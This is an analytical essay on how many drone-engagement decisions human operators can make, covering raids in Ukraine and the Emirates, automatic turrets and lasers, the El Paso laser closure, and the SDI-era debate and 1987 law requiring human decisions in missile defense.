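The defense could add operators. Four can make 120 decisions in the window, enough for 100 drones if every shot hits, and five can also cover the expected misses. Against 1,000 drones, it would need 34 operators even if every shot hit. Each would also have to watch a separate sector of the sky, and if most of the drones came through one sector, the operators watching the others could do little to help.

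A radar that detects the slow drones at 40 kilometers instead of 20 lengthens the crew's window to about 740 seconds, enough for two operators to make 148 decisions. If the drones fly at 600 kilometers per hour and are detected at 20 kilometers, the same two operators have only about 90 seconds, enough for 18 decisions.

The third option is to approve targets in groups. The computer could group ten tracks with similar speeds, heights and directions for an operator to approve at once. If checking a group takes 30 seconds, two operators can approve 20 groups, or 200 drones, in five minutes. Grouping saves time as long as checking ten drones together takes less than ten times as long as checking one.

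But 30 seconds for ten drones leaves only three seconds for each. The operator is mostly judging what the tracks have in common, and could approve engaging a light aircraft along with the drones around it. The software could set aside any track that looks different for a separate decision, but this protects the aircraft only if the software detects the difference.

Finally, a commander could approve a zone for a fixed time. For example, the system may fire for the next ten minutes at anything that enters a marked block of airspace and matches a set description. One decision then covers any number of drones, and how many the system can engage is limited by the number of weapons and how quickly they can fire.

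When an operator approves a group of targets, every target is already on the screen, whereas approving a zone lets the system later fire at objects that nobody had detected when the permission began. Zone approval is therefore automatic engagement within a set area and time limit.

| Method, with a 300-second window | Covered out of 100 drones | Covered out of 1,000 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Two operators, one drone at a time, 10 s each | 60 | 60 |
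| Four operators, one drone at a time, 10 s each | 100 | 120 |
| Two operators, groups of ten, 30 s per group | 100 | 200 |
| One approval for a zone | 100 | 1,000, if there are enough weapons |

### How many drones come at once?

Russia's largest drone raids on Ukraine grew about eightfold in a year and a half. The record in November 2024 was 188 drones, according to Romanenko (2024), *Russia sets new record for drone launches, attacking Ukraine with 188 drones*. On March 24, 2026, Russia launched 948 drones, according to *Russia* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Newsmax. On May 13 and 14, it launched 1,567 drones and 56 missiles, killing 24 people in Kyiv. In mid-November, the Kyiv Independent's *Record number of Ukrainian drones launched at Russia* still listed this as Russia's largest drone attack.

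Ukraine stopped most of the drones. *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine’s interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026) reports that the rate fell in 2025, to 80.2 percent in December, and recovered to 90 percent by March. *Понад 8 000 ракет і дронів за місяць* (Channel 24, 2026) reports that Ukraine stopped 91.7 percent of 8,150 drones in May, and 93 percent of those in the record attack. For one day of that attack, *Рекордный массированный ракетно-дроновый удар по Украине. МО РФ* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) cites the Ukrainian command, which counted 1,428 drones and said it stopped 95 percent of them. These figures come from Ukrainian authorities, who have an interest in showing that the defense works.

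Iran's attacks on the United Arab Emirates in 2026 combined fewer drones with many more ballistic missiles. On February 28, the first day, the Emirates detected 209 drones and 137 ballistic missiles and intercepted 195 of the drones (Aletihad, 2026). By March 3 the count had reached 812 drones (Binnie, *Iran conflict 2026*, 2026). The defenses destroyed 755 of them, or 93 percent (ARY News, *UAE defence ministry says majority of 186 Iranian missiles intercepted*, 2026).

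The attacks then became smaller. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iranian Ballistic Missiles, Cruise Missiles, and Drones* (2026) links the decline up to March 14 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran's ability to retaliate. On March 31 the Emirates engaged 36 drones, bringing the total to 1,977, according to the defense publisher Janes (2026).

The size of a raid doesn't show how many decisions a crew faces at once, because the drones arrive over many hours. Russia claimed to have shot down 1,441 Ukrainian drones in one night, according to NDTV Profit's *1,441 Ukrainian Drones Downed Overnight Over Russian Regions, Russia Claims* (2026). For another attack, Fakti.bg's *Russia reports massive Ukrainian attack involving 1,246 drones* quotes Moscow's mayor, who counted 462 drones flying toward the region over eight hours. Nobody has independently verified the Russian figures.

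| Attack | Drones | Duration | Average per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, November 25–26, 2024 | 188 | about 13 hours | 0.2 |
| Ukraine, March 24, 2026 | 948 | 24 hours | 0.7 |
| Ukraine, May 13–14, 2026 | 1,567 | over 30 hours | 0.9 |
| Russia, November 16–17, 2026 | 1,441 shot down | one night, taken as 12 hours | 2 |
| Moscow region, late November 2026 | 462 | 8 hours | 1 |
| The model's example | 100 | 5 minutes | 20 |

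Two operators who need ten seconds per decision can handle 12 drones a minute. The record raid on Ukraine, at its average pace, would have kept one operator busy for about nine seconds of each minute, but many crews across the country shared the work.

Average arrival rates understate the peak load on operators. On May 24, according to Channel 24, about 600 drones came in several waves together with cruise missiles, ballistic missiles and two Oreshnik intermediate-range missiles. If all 600 drones had arrived within one hour, they would have averaged ten a minute, which the two operators could in theory just manage. If 150 of them had reached one part of Kyiv within five minutes, the two operators would have missed 90. Analysts at the Institute for the Study of War found that Russia increasingly uses drones to overload the defenses before missiles arrive, so it has a reason to concentrate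 them.

Even at a high interception rate, more drones get through as raids grow. Thomas Withington of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, says in Business Standard's *Russia says it shot down record 1,336 Ukrainian drones in overnight attacks* (2026) that, as a rule of thumb, about 10 percent get through and hit their targets. If defenders stop 93 percent of 1,567 drones, about 110 still get through. Commanders under that pressure will look for any way to raise the rate, but automating approval helps only if drones get through because approval is slow.

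### Who controlled the interceptions?

Defenders can stop some drones without deciding to shoot them. In the November 2024 raid, Ukrainian forces shot down 76 drones, while 95 disappeared from radar, probably because of jamming. A single order to jam can affect every drone within reach, so half of the drones in that raid may have needed no individual decisions.

By 2026 Ukraine relied heavily on interceptor drones, small aircraft that destroy attack drones in the air. On May 24 they made more than 40 percent of the drone shootdowns, according to an adviser to the defense minister. They destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones that month, according to the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, in UNN's *У травні українські дрони-перехоплювачі знищили понад 3,5 тисячі російських безпілотників* (2026). A pilot flies the standard version by remote control. People therefore probably chose the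 target in a large share of these interceptions, and Ukraine stopped over 90 percent of very large raids without handing most decisions to machines.

The Emirati figures cover targets detected and destroyed, but not whether crews approved each shot or used an automatic mode, so they aren't evidence either way.

### Interceptor pilots and self-aiming guns

Ukraine has both put many human-piloted interceptors in the air and used interceptors or gun turrets that do the final steering and aiming automatically.

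A piloted interceptor leaves the most control to a person, who picks the target, follows it on video and can turn the interceptor away until the last moment. But each interception occupies a pilot. If an interception took five minutes and the defense had only five minutes to stop 100 drones, it would need 100 pilots.

Self-steering interceptors reduce that number. Channel 24's *Українські дрони-перехоплювачі вже автономно збивають "Шахеди"* (2026) reports that a company in Brave1, Ukraine's defense technology cluster, has automated 95 percent of the process from launch to kill. This figure is not a hit rate. The operator now only chooses the target, according to KP.UA's *Українські дрони почали самостійно збивати "шахеди"*. If that takes ten seconds instead of five minutes, one person can start 30 interceptions in five minutes.

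Ukraine's turrets have moved further toward automatic fire. In May 2026, Interfax-Ukraine's *AI turret for drone interception deployed on front lines* described a gun that finds and tracks a drone and calculates its path, after which an operator confirms the kill by pressing a button. More than ten front-line units were using it. In October, the air force announced that turrets around Kyiv had shot down their first jet-powered drones. According to Babel's *Ukrainian military shoots down Russian jet UAVs from robotic turrets*, these turrets can open fire without direct operator intervention. They may be a different design from the front-line gun, so this doesn't prove that Ukraine removed the confirmation step from an existing weapon.

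| System | The machine's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| Piloted interceptor drone | Sends video and follows steering commands | Chooses the target and flies to impact |
| Self-steering interceptor, June 2026 | Does most of the work from launch to kill | Chooses the target |
| Front-line turret, May 2026 | Detects, tracks and calculates the path | Presses a button to confirm |
| Kyiv turrets, October 2026 | Detect the target and open fire | No direct part in the shot |

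The drones' speed explains the turrets better than their number does. Russia's newest jet-powered drone, the Geran-5, flies at up to 600 kilometers per hour, according to the Kyiv Independent's *New interceptor drone destroys two Russian Geran-5 drones in first week*. CNA's *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones* puts the turrets' range at a little over one kilometer. The drone can cover that distance in about six seconds, so an operator who needs ten is too slow to stop even one. Katola (2026), in *Ukraine’s new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reports that mobile gun crews' time to react has fallen from about a minute to as little as six seconds.

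A person could approve the target before it comes within range of the gun. A Geran-5 20 kilometers away is still two minutes out, so an operator could approve its destruction then and leave only the timing of the shot to the turret. This requires a radar network that can pass the approved target's track to the right gun. A turret that finds targets only with its own camera can't use the extra time.

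Automatic gun turrets have not solved the problem of jet drones. UNN's *Ukrainian interceptors are already shooting down more than half of jet-powered "Shaheds"* reports that in September Ukraine stopped about 55 percent of more than 2,730 jet drones, compared with over 90 percent of ordinary Shaheds, the propeller-driven drones that Russia has long used. The air force spokesman told AFP that the turrets were not a complete solution and worked only when the drone approached at a suitable angle. Against jet drones, Ukraine relied mainly on fighter pilots, who often used cannon because they had so few missiles.

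Hardware seems to be the main bottleneck against jet-powered drones, and removing the operator wouldn't make interceptors faster. Most existing interceptor drones can't catch a jet, and Western suppliers don't make enough cheap jet engines, according to the Kyiv Independent's *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones*.

Some developers want to remove the operator anyway. Former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced in October that a new, faster interceptor had shot down two Geran-5s. In Interfax-Ukraine's *Former Defense Minister showcases combat results of new interceptor drone*, he says the goal is for it to detect and intercept drones without operator intervention. Such an interceptor could choose its targets over a much larger area than a fixed gun covers.

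### What the Pentagon's counter-drone office said, and what its successor says

In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini of the Joint Counter-Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Office, then the Pentagon's office for defense against small drones, said he expected attacks by hundreds or potentially thousands of drones. ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI*, a reprint of the Defense Department's release on his remarks, warns that a swarm may one day require faster decisions than a single human can make. But Pelini said his office had no authority to take the human out of the loop, because policy required a person "within the decision cycle at some point" to authorize the engagement.

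"At some point" is a loose requirement, and approving a group, or perhaps a zone, might satisfy it. Pelini also mentioned systems that would "operate within a set of parameters", which he didn't explain but which could mean zone approval. His account is stricter than that of Horowitz, who reads Directive 3000.09 as not requiring a human in the loop. The release also attributes the requirement to the rules of engagement, which can be stricter than the directive.

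Joint Interagency Task Force 401 has since replaced the office, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s New Counter-Drone Task Force to Arm Future ACE Airmen* reports. In the U.S. Army's *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Matt Ross, Joint Interagency Task Force-401 Commander* (2025), the task force's director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, said he wants decisions to stay decentralized because operators "just don't have time to go up to a higher level for approval". This gives engagement authority to the person at the weapon, not to the software.

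In the throughput model, requiring a one-minute call to headquarters for each decision cuts the number two operators can make in five minutes from 60 to ten. Ross also wants filters that give operators the information they need without overwhelming them, which could shorten each decision further. In an interview with the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, he argued for sensors outside a base's perimeter to "increase our decision space". All of these measures let people handle more decisions before a machine has to take over.

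The task force is also automating the interception itself. Its Bumblebee V2 is a small drone that rams other drones, without explosives, so that it can be used over American bases. Scher (2026) writes in *Rangers assess Bumblebee V2 at Fort Benning for homeland defense* that it tracks and intercepts autonomously "with operator oversight", which could describe either a human in the loop or a human on the loop. The task force awarded a three-year, $500 million contract for the system in May 2026.

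One of its senior soldiers, Sergeant Major Rowley, told AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, that the V2 would bring "less reliance on the operator", but he told Janes that the technology was "definitely not there yet". At the Fort Benning demonstration, the reporter saw a Bumblebee lock onto a target at low altitude and then lose it. The software has trouble picking out a drone against trees. If an operator has to step in after such failures, the interceptor saves less time than it does in the model.

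The defense secretary continued the pressure to move quickly with a new order on October 2, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). A spokesperson said the task force would not accept slow bureaucracy in the face of a fast threat.

### Which raids force automatic engagement?

Two operators at one site, each taking ten seconds per decision, can approve targets individually for up to 12 drones a minute. The raids on Ukraine and the Emirates averaged well below that rate, even counted across the whole country. Between 12 and 40 drones a minute, the crew has to approve targets in groups of ten, or the defense has to add people. A concentrated wave against one city could reach this range.

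Two operators can't keep up with more than 40 drones a minute, even when they approve targets in groups. A thousand drones in five minutes would require ten operators approving in groups, which a large base or a national command center could provide. A small site probably couldn't keep ten people on watch for an attack that large, which might never come, so zone approval for a few minutes would be more practical. Volume alone therefore makes automatic engagement necessary only where the defense can't spread the work over more people.

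Grouping also depends on the attack being uniform. If drones, decoys and cruise missiles arrive together at different heights and speeds, the computer can form fewer groups, and the limit moves back toward 12 a minute.

Adding operators doesn't help when the time available is shorter than a single decision takes. A crew using a gun with a range of one kilometer has this problem against even one jet drone if no one has approved the engagement in advance. Late detection can create nearly the same problem with slow drones. If a radar first detects ordinary drones 5 kilometers from a base, the crew has 42 seconds. In that time, two operators can approve engagements against eight drones one at a time, or against two groups of ten, so a raid of 30 would be too many.

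## What do laser and microwave weapons change?

A directed-energy weapon damages its target with a beam of laser light or high-power microwaves. The beam covers 2.5 kilometers in less than a hundred-thousandth of a second, so the crew does not have to give up decision time for an interceptor to reach the target. But a laser needs time to damage the target, and a microwave beam can hit things the crew did not intend to hit.

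A laser heats one spot on a drone until the beam burns through. Military Times' *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases* (2026) reports that the maker Kord's truck-mounted Firefly laser typically needs a few seconds on a small drone. This dwell time is generally longer for weaker lasers. A laser may therefore be no quicker than a gun against a single drone, but each shot is very cheap and there is no ammunition to reload.

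A microwave weapon sends out a wider beam than a laser and overwhelms electronics, so it can stop several drones at once. Ordinary jamming only breaks the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but microwaves can disrupt or damage the drone's own circuits, as volny.centrum.cz's *49 dronů, jediný pulz. Pentagon vybral mikrovlnnou zbraň* (2026) explains. They should therefore also work on drones that fly preset routes without a pilot. The beam affects friendly drones the same way as hostile ones.

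### What human approval costs a laser

Suppose a group of drones flies toward a base at 50 meters per second, and the base's laser has a usable range of 2,500 meters. The drones cross that distance in 50 seconds. If the laser must hold its beam on each drone for 5 seconds and takes 1 second to turn to the next, it spends 6 seconds per drone and can stop 8 of them in that time.

Now suppose a person has to approve each shot, and each approval takes 4 seconds. If the laser sits idle during each approval, it spends 10 seconds per drone and stops only 5. But the operator can approve the next target while the beam is on the current one, so only the first shot has to wait and the laser stops 7.

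If a radar detects the drones early enough for the operator to approve all the targets before they come within range, the crew can avoid even that loss, and the laser again stops 8.

| How the crew works | Drones stopped, 5 s dwell | Drones stopped, 2 s dwell |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, no approval | 8 | 16 |
| Laser waits for approval before each shot | 5 | 7 |
| Operator approves the next target while the laser fires | 7 | 11 |
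| Operator approves all targets before they come into range | 8 | 16 |

The number of extra lasers needed to allow for human approval depends largely on when operators approve each target. To stop 100 drones that arrive together, a base would need 13 lasers if they fire automatically. With human approval, it would need 15 if operators approve the next target during each shot, or 20 if the lasers wait for approval between shots.

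The right-hand column shows why the problem may return with more powerful lasers. If the laser needs only 3 seconds per drone and the operator needs 4, the laser has to wait after every shot. With a second operator, people could still keep up and the total would rise from 11 to 15, but the base would have to staff the extra post.

These figures assume that the drones arrive together and that the beam works equally well at every distance. In practice the beam weakens with distance, so the first shots would take longest. Approvals given early can go out of date if a drone turns away or an airliner passes behind it, so the operator needs a way to cancel them.

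The speed of jet-powered drones limits a laser more than waiting for human approval does. At 600 kilometers per hour, the drones cross the laser's range in 15 seconds, so even a laser that fires automatically stops only two. INSS's *A Breakthrough for Air Defense?* (2026) cites a media report that a Ukrainian laser has shot down a jet-powered drone for the first time, but one success doesn't show how the laser would perform against several.

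The order of targets matters too, because every poor choice uses up 6 of the 50 seconds. In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), who support Golden Dome, point out that Firefly's specification describes what the laser can detect, track and defeat, but not what it should engage first. The command-and-control system that feeds the laser sets that order, so an operator who approves every shot may be working through a list that a computer has already ranked.

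### One approval for a whole swarm

Epirus, the US maker of the Leonidas microwave weapon, demonstrated it at Camp Atterbury, Indiana, in August 2025. According to the company, Leonidas disabled all 61 target drones across five scenarios, including 49 with a single burst. Attackers could spread their drones out so that each burst disables fewer of them.

If the result holds up, it weakens the case for automatic fire against swarms, because one four-second approval would cover all 49 drones. Approving them one by one would take more than three minutes.

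However, the operator would be approving an attack on everything in a block of air. Even if software flags an aircraft in the middle of the swarm, the beam can't avoid hitting it. A defense that also relies on interceptor drones could therefore hit its own aircraft. Military Times notes that the wide beam also raises concern about nearby electronic systems.

### What armed forces have fielded

Israel has the most combat experience with laser weapons. In *Lasers against Hezbollah*, Lappin reports that an Israeli defense official credited a small laser with more than 40 interceptions during the fighting that ended in November 2024. On December 28, 2025, the Defense Ministry and the manufacturer Rafael delivered the first operational Iron Beam, a larger laser, to the army. Iron Beam had intercepted rockets, mortar rounds and drones in tests, according to EDR Magazine's *Rafael Delivers 1st operational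 High-Power Laser System Iron Beam to the IDF* (2025).

Iron Beam played little part in the 2026 war with Iran. In May, the Israeli air force said it had made only limited use of the laser and that the military needed 14 batteries for a real effect, according to Newsbomb, a Greek news site that relayed a Jerusalem Post report. In August, *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but 'game-changing' laser shield remains offline* (Zomer, 2026) described the system as still not operational. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use as laser system* predicts that it will have a bigger role by the end of the year.

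A source told Lappin in March that Iron Dome was coping well and that lasers have to be placed fairly close to the area under threat. This makes lasers hard to use for area defense. A laser with a range of 2.5 kilometers covers about 20 square kilometers, so a city of 1,000 square kilometers would need more than 50, each still a point-defense weapon.

The United States is moving from tests to regular use:

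- In October 2025, a LOCUST laser made by AeroVironment tracked and defeated target drones from the deck of the aircraft carrier *George H.W. Bush*, according to the company.
- In September 2026, the Army ordered a 30-kilowatt version for $464.8 million. AeroVironment called it the first production contract for a US directed-energy weapon.
- On October 5, 2026, the Pentagon chose Leonidas and three lasers, including Firefly and a LOCUST, for a one-year trial at US bases. One of them, Boeing's compact laser, had defeated nearly 500 drones in tests and demonstrations by 2024, at ranges from about 200 meters to 2.5 kilometers, according to Boeing.

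Officials describe the human role in different ways. Service members will operate the weapons in the trial. *Demystifying Directed Energy Starts at the Trigger* (Westman, 2026), an article by an AeroVironment executive, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took the controls of a LOCUST at a demonstration at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico and downed a drone within minutes of a brief introduction. Yet The Debrief quotes Hegseth as saying that, in a June test at the same range, a system using directed energy "autonomously cued, targeted, and eliminated" many incoming threats. That could mean automatic engagement, or a system in which a person still gives the final approval.

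### When a shot costs almost nothing

Expensive ammunition gives a crew a reason to hold fire, and Iron Dome lets some rockets land to save interceptors. In DefenseScoop's *Inside a ‘first of its kind’ counter-drone laser test* (2026), AeroVironment's chief executive says a Patriot missile costs about $4 million, while a laser shot usually costs about $3.

Brigadier General Ross of the counter-drone task force distrusts such comparisons. He told reporters that if a laser costs $6 million and fires once a year, nobody can claim that the shot cost 8 cents. His objection matters when deciding whether to buy a laser, but a crew deciding whether to fire already has one, so the next shot costs almost nothing more.

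During a raid, a shot still takes six seconds that the laser could use against another drone, so the crew has to be selective. When only one unidentified object is in the sky, the crew doesn't have that reason to hold back. That object is also more likely to be harmless in peacetime over home territory.

Some evidence from the US border with Mexico fits this concern. In late August 2026, soldiers shot down three drones with an Army laser. Officials linked the drones to drug cartels, and the commander said that his force would "not tolerate hostile surveillance", according to The Ritz Herald's *Army Laser System Stops Three Drones at Southern Border*. An army would be very unlikely to fire a $4 million missile at each of those drones.

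But the low cost of lasers can't explain most of the shootdowns along the southern border. Eurasia Review's *U.S. Builds Momentum Shooting Down Drones Along Southern Border* (2026) calls lasers decisive in a campaign that disabled about 400 drones through August. It also reports that the Army's laser arrived only on August 24 and downed 11 drones in ten days. Before that, troops mostly interfered with the drones' communications, which is also cheap.

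### The El Paso closure

A laser beam keeps going if it misses the drone or if the drone falls out of its path. The crew therefore has to identify the drone and know what is behind it.

This problem led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, to ground all flights up to 18,000 feet around El Paso, Texas, late on February 10, 2026. The ban was set to last ten days, but the FAA lifted it after about eight hours, according to Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser*. Airlines canceled seven arrivals and seven departures, The Texas Tribune (2026) reports, and medical flights had to divert.

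The transportation secretary blamed the closure on a cartel drone. But people familiar with the events told several news organizations that the Pentagon had allowed US Customs and Border Protection to use a counter-drone laser without coordinating with the FAA. The FAA and the Pentagon had planned to discuss the laser's risks on February 20. The sources' accounts agree well enough to establish that a dispute over the laser led to the closure.

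Accounts differ on what the laser hit. NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) cites a US official who said the supposed drone now appeared to have been a party balloon. OPB's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the shot hit no target. According to Lopez's *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report* (2026), the congressman was still asking for an official report in June.

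Later in February, soldiers near Fort Hancock, Texas, used a laser to shoot down one of the border agency's drones. The agency had launched it without telling the military task force at the border, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026).

People fired the laser in both cases, so neither incident shows a failure of automatic engagement, but an automatic system might have made the same mistakes. A minimum target speed, like the one on the Phalanx, would keep it from firing at a drifting balloon but also at a hovering drone. It also couldn't tell a border agency's drone from a cartel's by the way it flies.

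### Clearing the sky behind the target

The military tried to answer the FAA's concerns at White Sands on March 7 and 8. Testers fired the Army's laser from its maximum effective range at the fuselage of a Boeing 767 on the ground for up to eight seconds. The task force said this caused no structural damage, but an airliner closer to the laser would receive a stronger beam. The laser may also endanger aircrews' eyes, and the tests gathered information on that risk, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *JIATF-401, FAA Complete Counter-Drone Laser Tests at White Sands*.

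The testers also flew aircraft behind simulated targets to check an automatic shut-off, which stops the laser when it detects the position signal of a commercial plane in the line of fire. At one point, the laser was tracking a target without firing when it shut down. The testers found that it had picked up an airliner bound for Albuquerque, many miles away, within about one degree of its line of sight. At 100 kilometers, one degree spans about 1.7 kilometers.

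The shut-off reverses the usual human-on-the-loop arrangement, because the machine can block a person's shot. It need not restrict the defense much. If 20 airliners were spread evenly over the lowest ten degrees of sky around a laser, safety zones one degree across would block less than half a percent of that band. The share would be higher near an airport, where planes follow each other along the same approach.

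Aircraft that don't broadcast their position are a harder problem. The FAA now requires aircraft near affected parts of the southern border to carry a transmitter that does this, according to FOD News' *FAA Greenlights Anti-Drone Laser Weapons Near Commercial Flight Paths Along US Border*. A country that wanted automatic lasers around many cities would need a similar rule there, or sensors that reliably find every aircraft that isn't broadcasting. An attacker could also broadcast a false airliner signal behind its drones to make the lasers stop.

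On April 10, the FAA and the Pentagon announced a safety agreement. The FAA (2026) said that lasers with proper controls "do not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft". Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026) reports that the agreement allows pre-approved use under defined conditions, which should reduce emergency closures. The agencies have not published the text.

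A laser fired upward can also hit a satellite behind its target. A beam too weak to damage a satellite's structure might still harm a camera designed to collect faint light. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so defenders can calculate in advance when one will cross a given line of fire. But a drone can approach from any direction, so the laser's computer would need those times for the whole sky, and a satellite missing from its list would have no protection. If the computer loses its data on satellites or air traffic during an attack, defenders have to stop automatic fire or risk hitting a satellite or aircraft.

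## How did the United States treat automatic missile defense in the 1980s?

Four decades before Golden Dome, the United States set out to defend the whole country with weapons in orbit. In a televised speech in March 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced a decision that "offers a new hope for our children in the 21st century", according to the text in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023). The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program that critics called Star Wars, followed.

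In 1988, the Office of Technology Assessment described the SDI office's plan to build the defense in three phases. The first would make Soviet planners less sure how an attack would turn out, the second would protect many important targets, and the third would remove the threat from nuclear ballistic missiles. Even the first phase called for interceptors in orbit to attack missiles on the way up and ground-based rockets to attack warheads in space.

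The orbital layer would also work in the post-boost phase, the minutes after the main engines stop, when a small craft at the top of the missile releases warheads and decoys one by one. Some Soviet missiles carried ten warheads. Hitting such a missile before the release could stop all ten, while a midcourse defense would have to find each warhead among the decoys. But hitting a missile that early leaves only seconds to decide, so the plan raised the question of whether a person would make that decision.

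### The 1984 hearing

In April 1984 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee questioned administration officials about automatic missile defense. They included George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, and Robert Cooper, the director of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to newspaper reports, the officials acknowledged that a boost-phase defense might have to react so fast that computers would make the decision to fire. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the president that he was out of the decision-making. Keyworth replied that he had not told him.

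Senator Joseph Biden raised the possibility that the president might make a mistake. Cooper suggested that the technology might prevent that. Biden replied that Cooper had convinced him only that he didn't want Cooper running the program.

The senators asked about the president, but a defense can act too fast for the president to decide and still leave time for someone else to. An aide has to find the president, connect the call and explain what the satellites have detected, which could easily take longer than the missile's engines burn. An officer already at a console needs only to look at the screen and press a button. If the president has authorized that officer in advance to engage, a person still decides after the launch.

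### Why Parnas thought nobody could trust the software

A year later the argument moved from the president to the computers. David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked on Navy aircraft programs, joined a panel that advised the SDI office on computing and soon resigned from it. He gave his reasons in a set of short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). His argument runs roughly as follows:

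1. Programmers would have to write the software from assumptions about Soviet missiles, decoys and tactics. The Soviet Union would keep these secret and could change them at any time.
2. Testing a program tells engineers less than testing a bridge. If a bridge holds 10 tons and 20 tons, it will hold 15. A program that handles two cases correctly can still fail on a case between them.
3. Large programs therefore become reliable through use. People run them, errors appear, and programmers correct them.
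4. A missile defense could not go through this process, because nobody can stage a realistic nuclear attack in order to find the errors.
5. The real attack would be over too quickly for anyone to correct the program while it was running.

Testing every combination of conditions in missile defense software would be impractical. A program with only 30 independent yes-or-no conditions has about a billion combinations, which would take 34 years to test at one per second, and missile defense software would have far more conditions.

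Parnas also rejected the suggestion that mathematicians could prove the program correct. A proof shows only that a program does what its specification requires. If the specification describes the wrong decoys, a program proven correct will still shoot at the wrong objects.

He concluded that the United States could never have confidence in the system. Without that confidence it would have to keep its own nuclear missiles as a deterrent, and the defense would not deliver what Reagan had promised.

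### The case for a decentralized system

The panel that Parnas had left, which became known as the Eastport Study Group, gave the most direct reply at the end of 1985. It agreed that the contractors' early designs would need overly complex software. The contractors had chosen the sensors and weapons first and assumed a central program could coordinate everything. The group argued that the SDI office should instead choose an architecture that made the software manageable, with clusters of satellites that could fight largely on their own.

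Smaller units are easier to test, and the failure of one doesn't necessarily bring down the rest. Engineers could simulate large attacks on computers and check parts of the simulation against experiments in space. They could also test the tracking software regularly on ordinary rocket launches, without firing a weapon. Other supporters pointed to the telephone network, which worked even though it was enormous and had no single point of control.

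Decentralization helps a great deal if the units fail for different reasons. Suppose ten clusters defend against an attack and each has a one-in-ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. But if every cluster runs the same program and the attack exposes the same error in each, the chance is still one in ten. Parnas also doubted that the clusters could be that independent, because they would need one another's data to track missiles precisely and tell warheads from decoys.

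The SDI office later took decentralization almost as far as it could go with Brilliant Pebbles, a design for small interceptors in orbit. Stein and colleagues explain that each interceptor would sit inside a satellite with its own sensors, so it would not need a second layer of satellites to detect launches and direct it. This removed many of the links that worried Parnas, but it would also have put the same program, with the same errors, on every interceptor.

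A related weakness of simulation is that it can only include what its designers think of. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails in fewer than one battle in ten, engineers need 29 successful trials in a row, assuming that the trials resemble the battles. A computer can run 29 simulated battles in an afternoon, but if the Soviet Union had developed a decoy that nobody put into the simulation, those successes would not show how the defense would handle it.

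### What the Office of Technology Assessment found

Congress asked the Office of Technology Assessment to study whether SDI was feasible, and specifically to examine the software. The office held a workshop in January 1987 and delivered a classified report at the end of August. The public version followed in May 1988 without the last three chapters, which covered ways to defeat the defense, because the Defense Department would not agree to their release.

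The report credited the researchers with "impressive technical achievements". It found that, on optimistic assumptions, the United States might be able to deploy a first phase between 1995 and 2000, which might destroy anywhere from a few to a modest fraction of the attacking Soviet ICBM warheads. Its foreword called producing dependable software "a formidable challenge" because realistic testing is difficult.

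That matches Parnas's main argument, though he was more certain. The office judged that there was a significant probability of a catastrophic failure the first time the country used the system in a real war. It answered the comparison with the telephone network by pointing out that the network had become dependable only after long use and many corrections, which a missile defense would not have.

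SDI officials replied that they could manage the problem and that the armed forces had fielded other systems without complete testing, including the Minuteman missile and Aegis. The comparison with Aegis is only partly convincing, because nobody could rehearse a full Soviet attack the way the Navy tests Aegis. The Navy can fly target drones at a ship, fire real missiles at them, correct the errors and repeat the test. Still, Aegis shows that a system can be useful before anyone has tested it in every condition, a possibility that Parnas's standard of trust largely rules out.

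Some conservatives distrusted the office. The Heritage Foundation's *Reassessing the Office of Technology* recounts how the Defense Department asked the office to withdraw a consultant's 1984 paper on beam weapons in space, citing "numerous errors". The office heard both sides for its later 1988 report. The advisory panel included Parnas, as well as Charles Seitz, who had argued publicly that the software was feasible, and an executive who had been SDI's chief scientist. Panel members did not have to endorse the report.

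The report also found that the SDI office and its contractors had not seriously studied what would happen if the United States and the Soviet Union both had similar defenses in orbit. Each country might then have a strong incentive to attack the other's defenses before its own were attacked. If both defenses could also fire without human approval, a software error on one side might start that exchange before anyone decided to.

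### What human approval could fix

A missile defense can fail by letting warheads through or by firing when there is no attack. Parnas and the Office of Technology Assessment were mainly concerned with warheads getting through. Having a person approve each shot does little to prevent this, because approval doesn't correct errors in the tracking software.

Human approval can prevent a false alarm from triggering a shot, but only if the person has some information that the faulty program didn't produce. Suppose an error makes a space launch appear on the screen as an ICBM. An officer who sees only the screen will probably approve the shot, while one who also has a list of announced launches or a second type of sensor has a reason to refuse.

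The limits of this protection became clear two months after the public report came out, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* fired on an airliner even though the ship's computer had its correct altitude.

### The human-decision law of 1987

Congress required a human decision anyway, in section 224 of the defense authorization act for the next two fiscal years, which became Public Law 100-180 on December 4, 1987. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Weapons development and procurement schedules* (2010) reproduce the section under the heading "SDI Architecture To Require Human Decision Making". It is a single sentence, and most of its effect depends on the exact wording.

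No federal agency may "plan for, fund, or otherwise support the development" of the systems the ban describes. An agency could therefore violate the ban long before anyone puts a weapon in orbit, for example by paying a contractor to design prohibited software.

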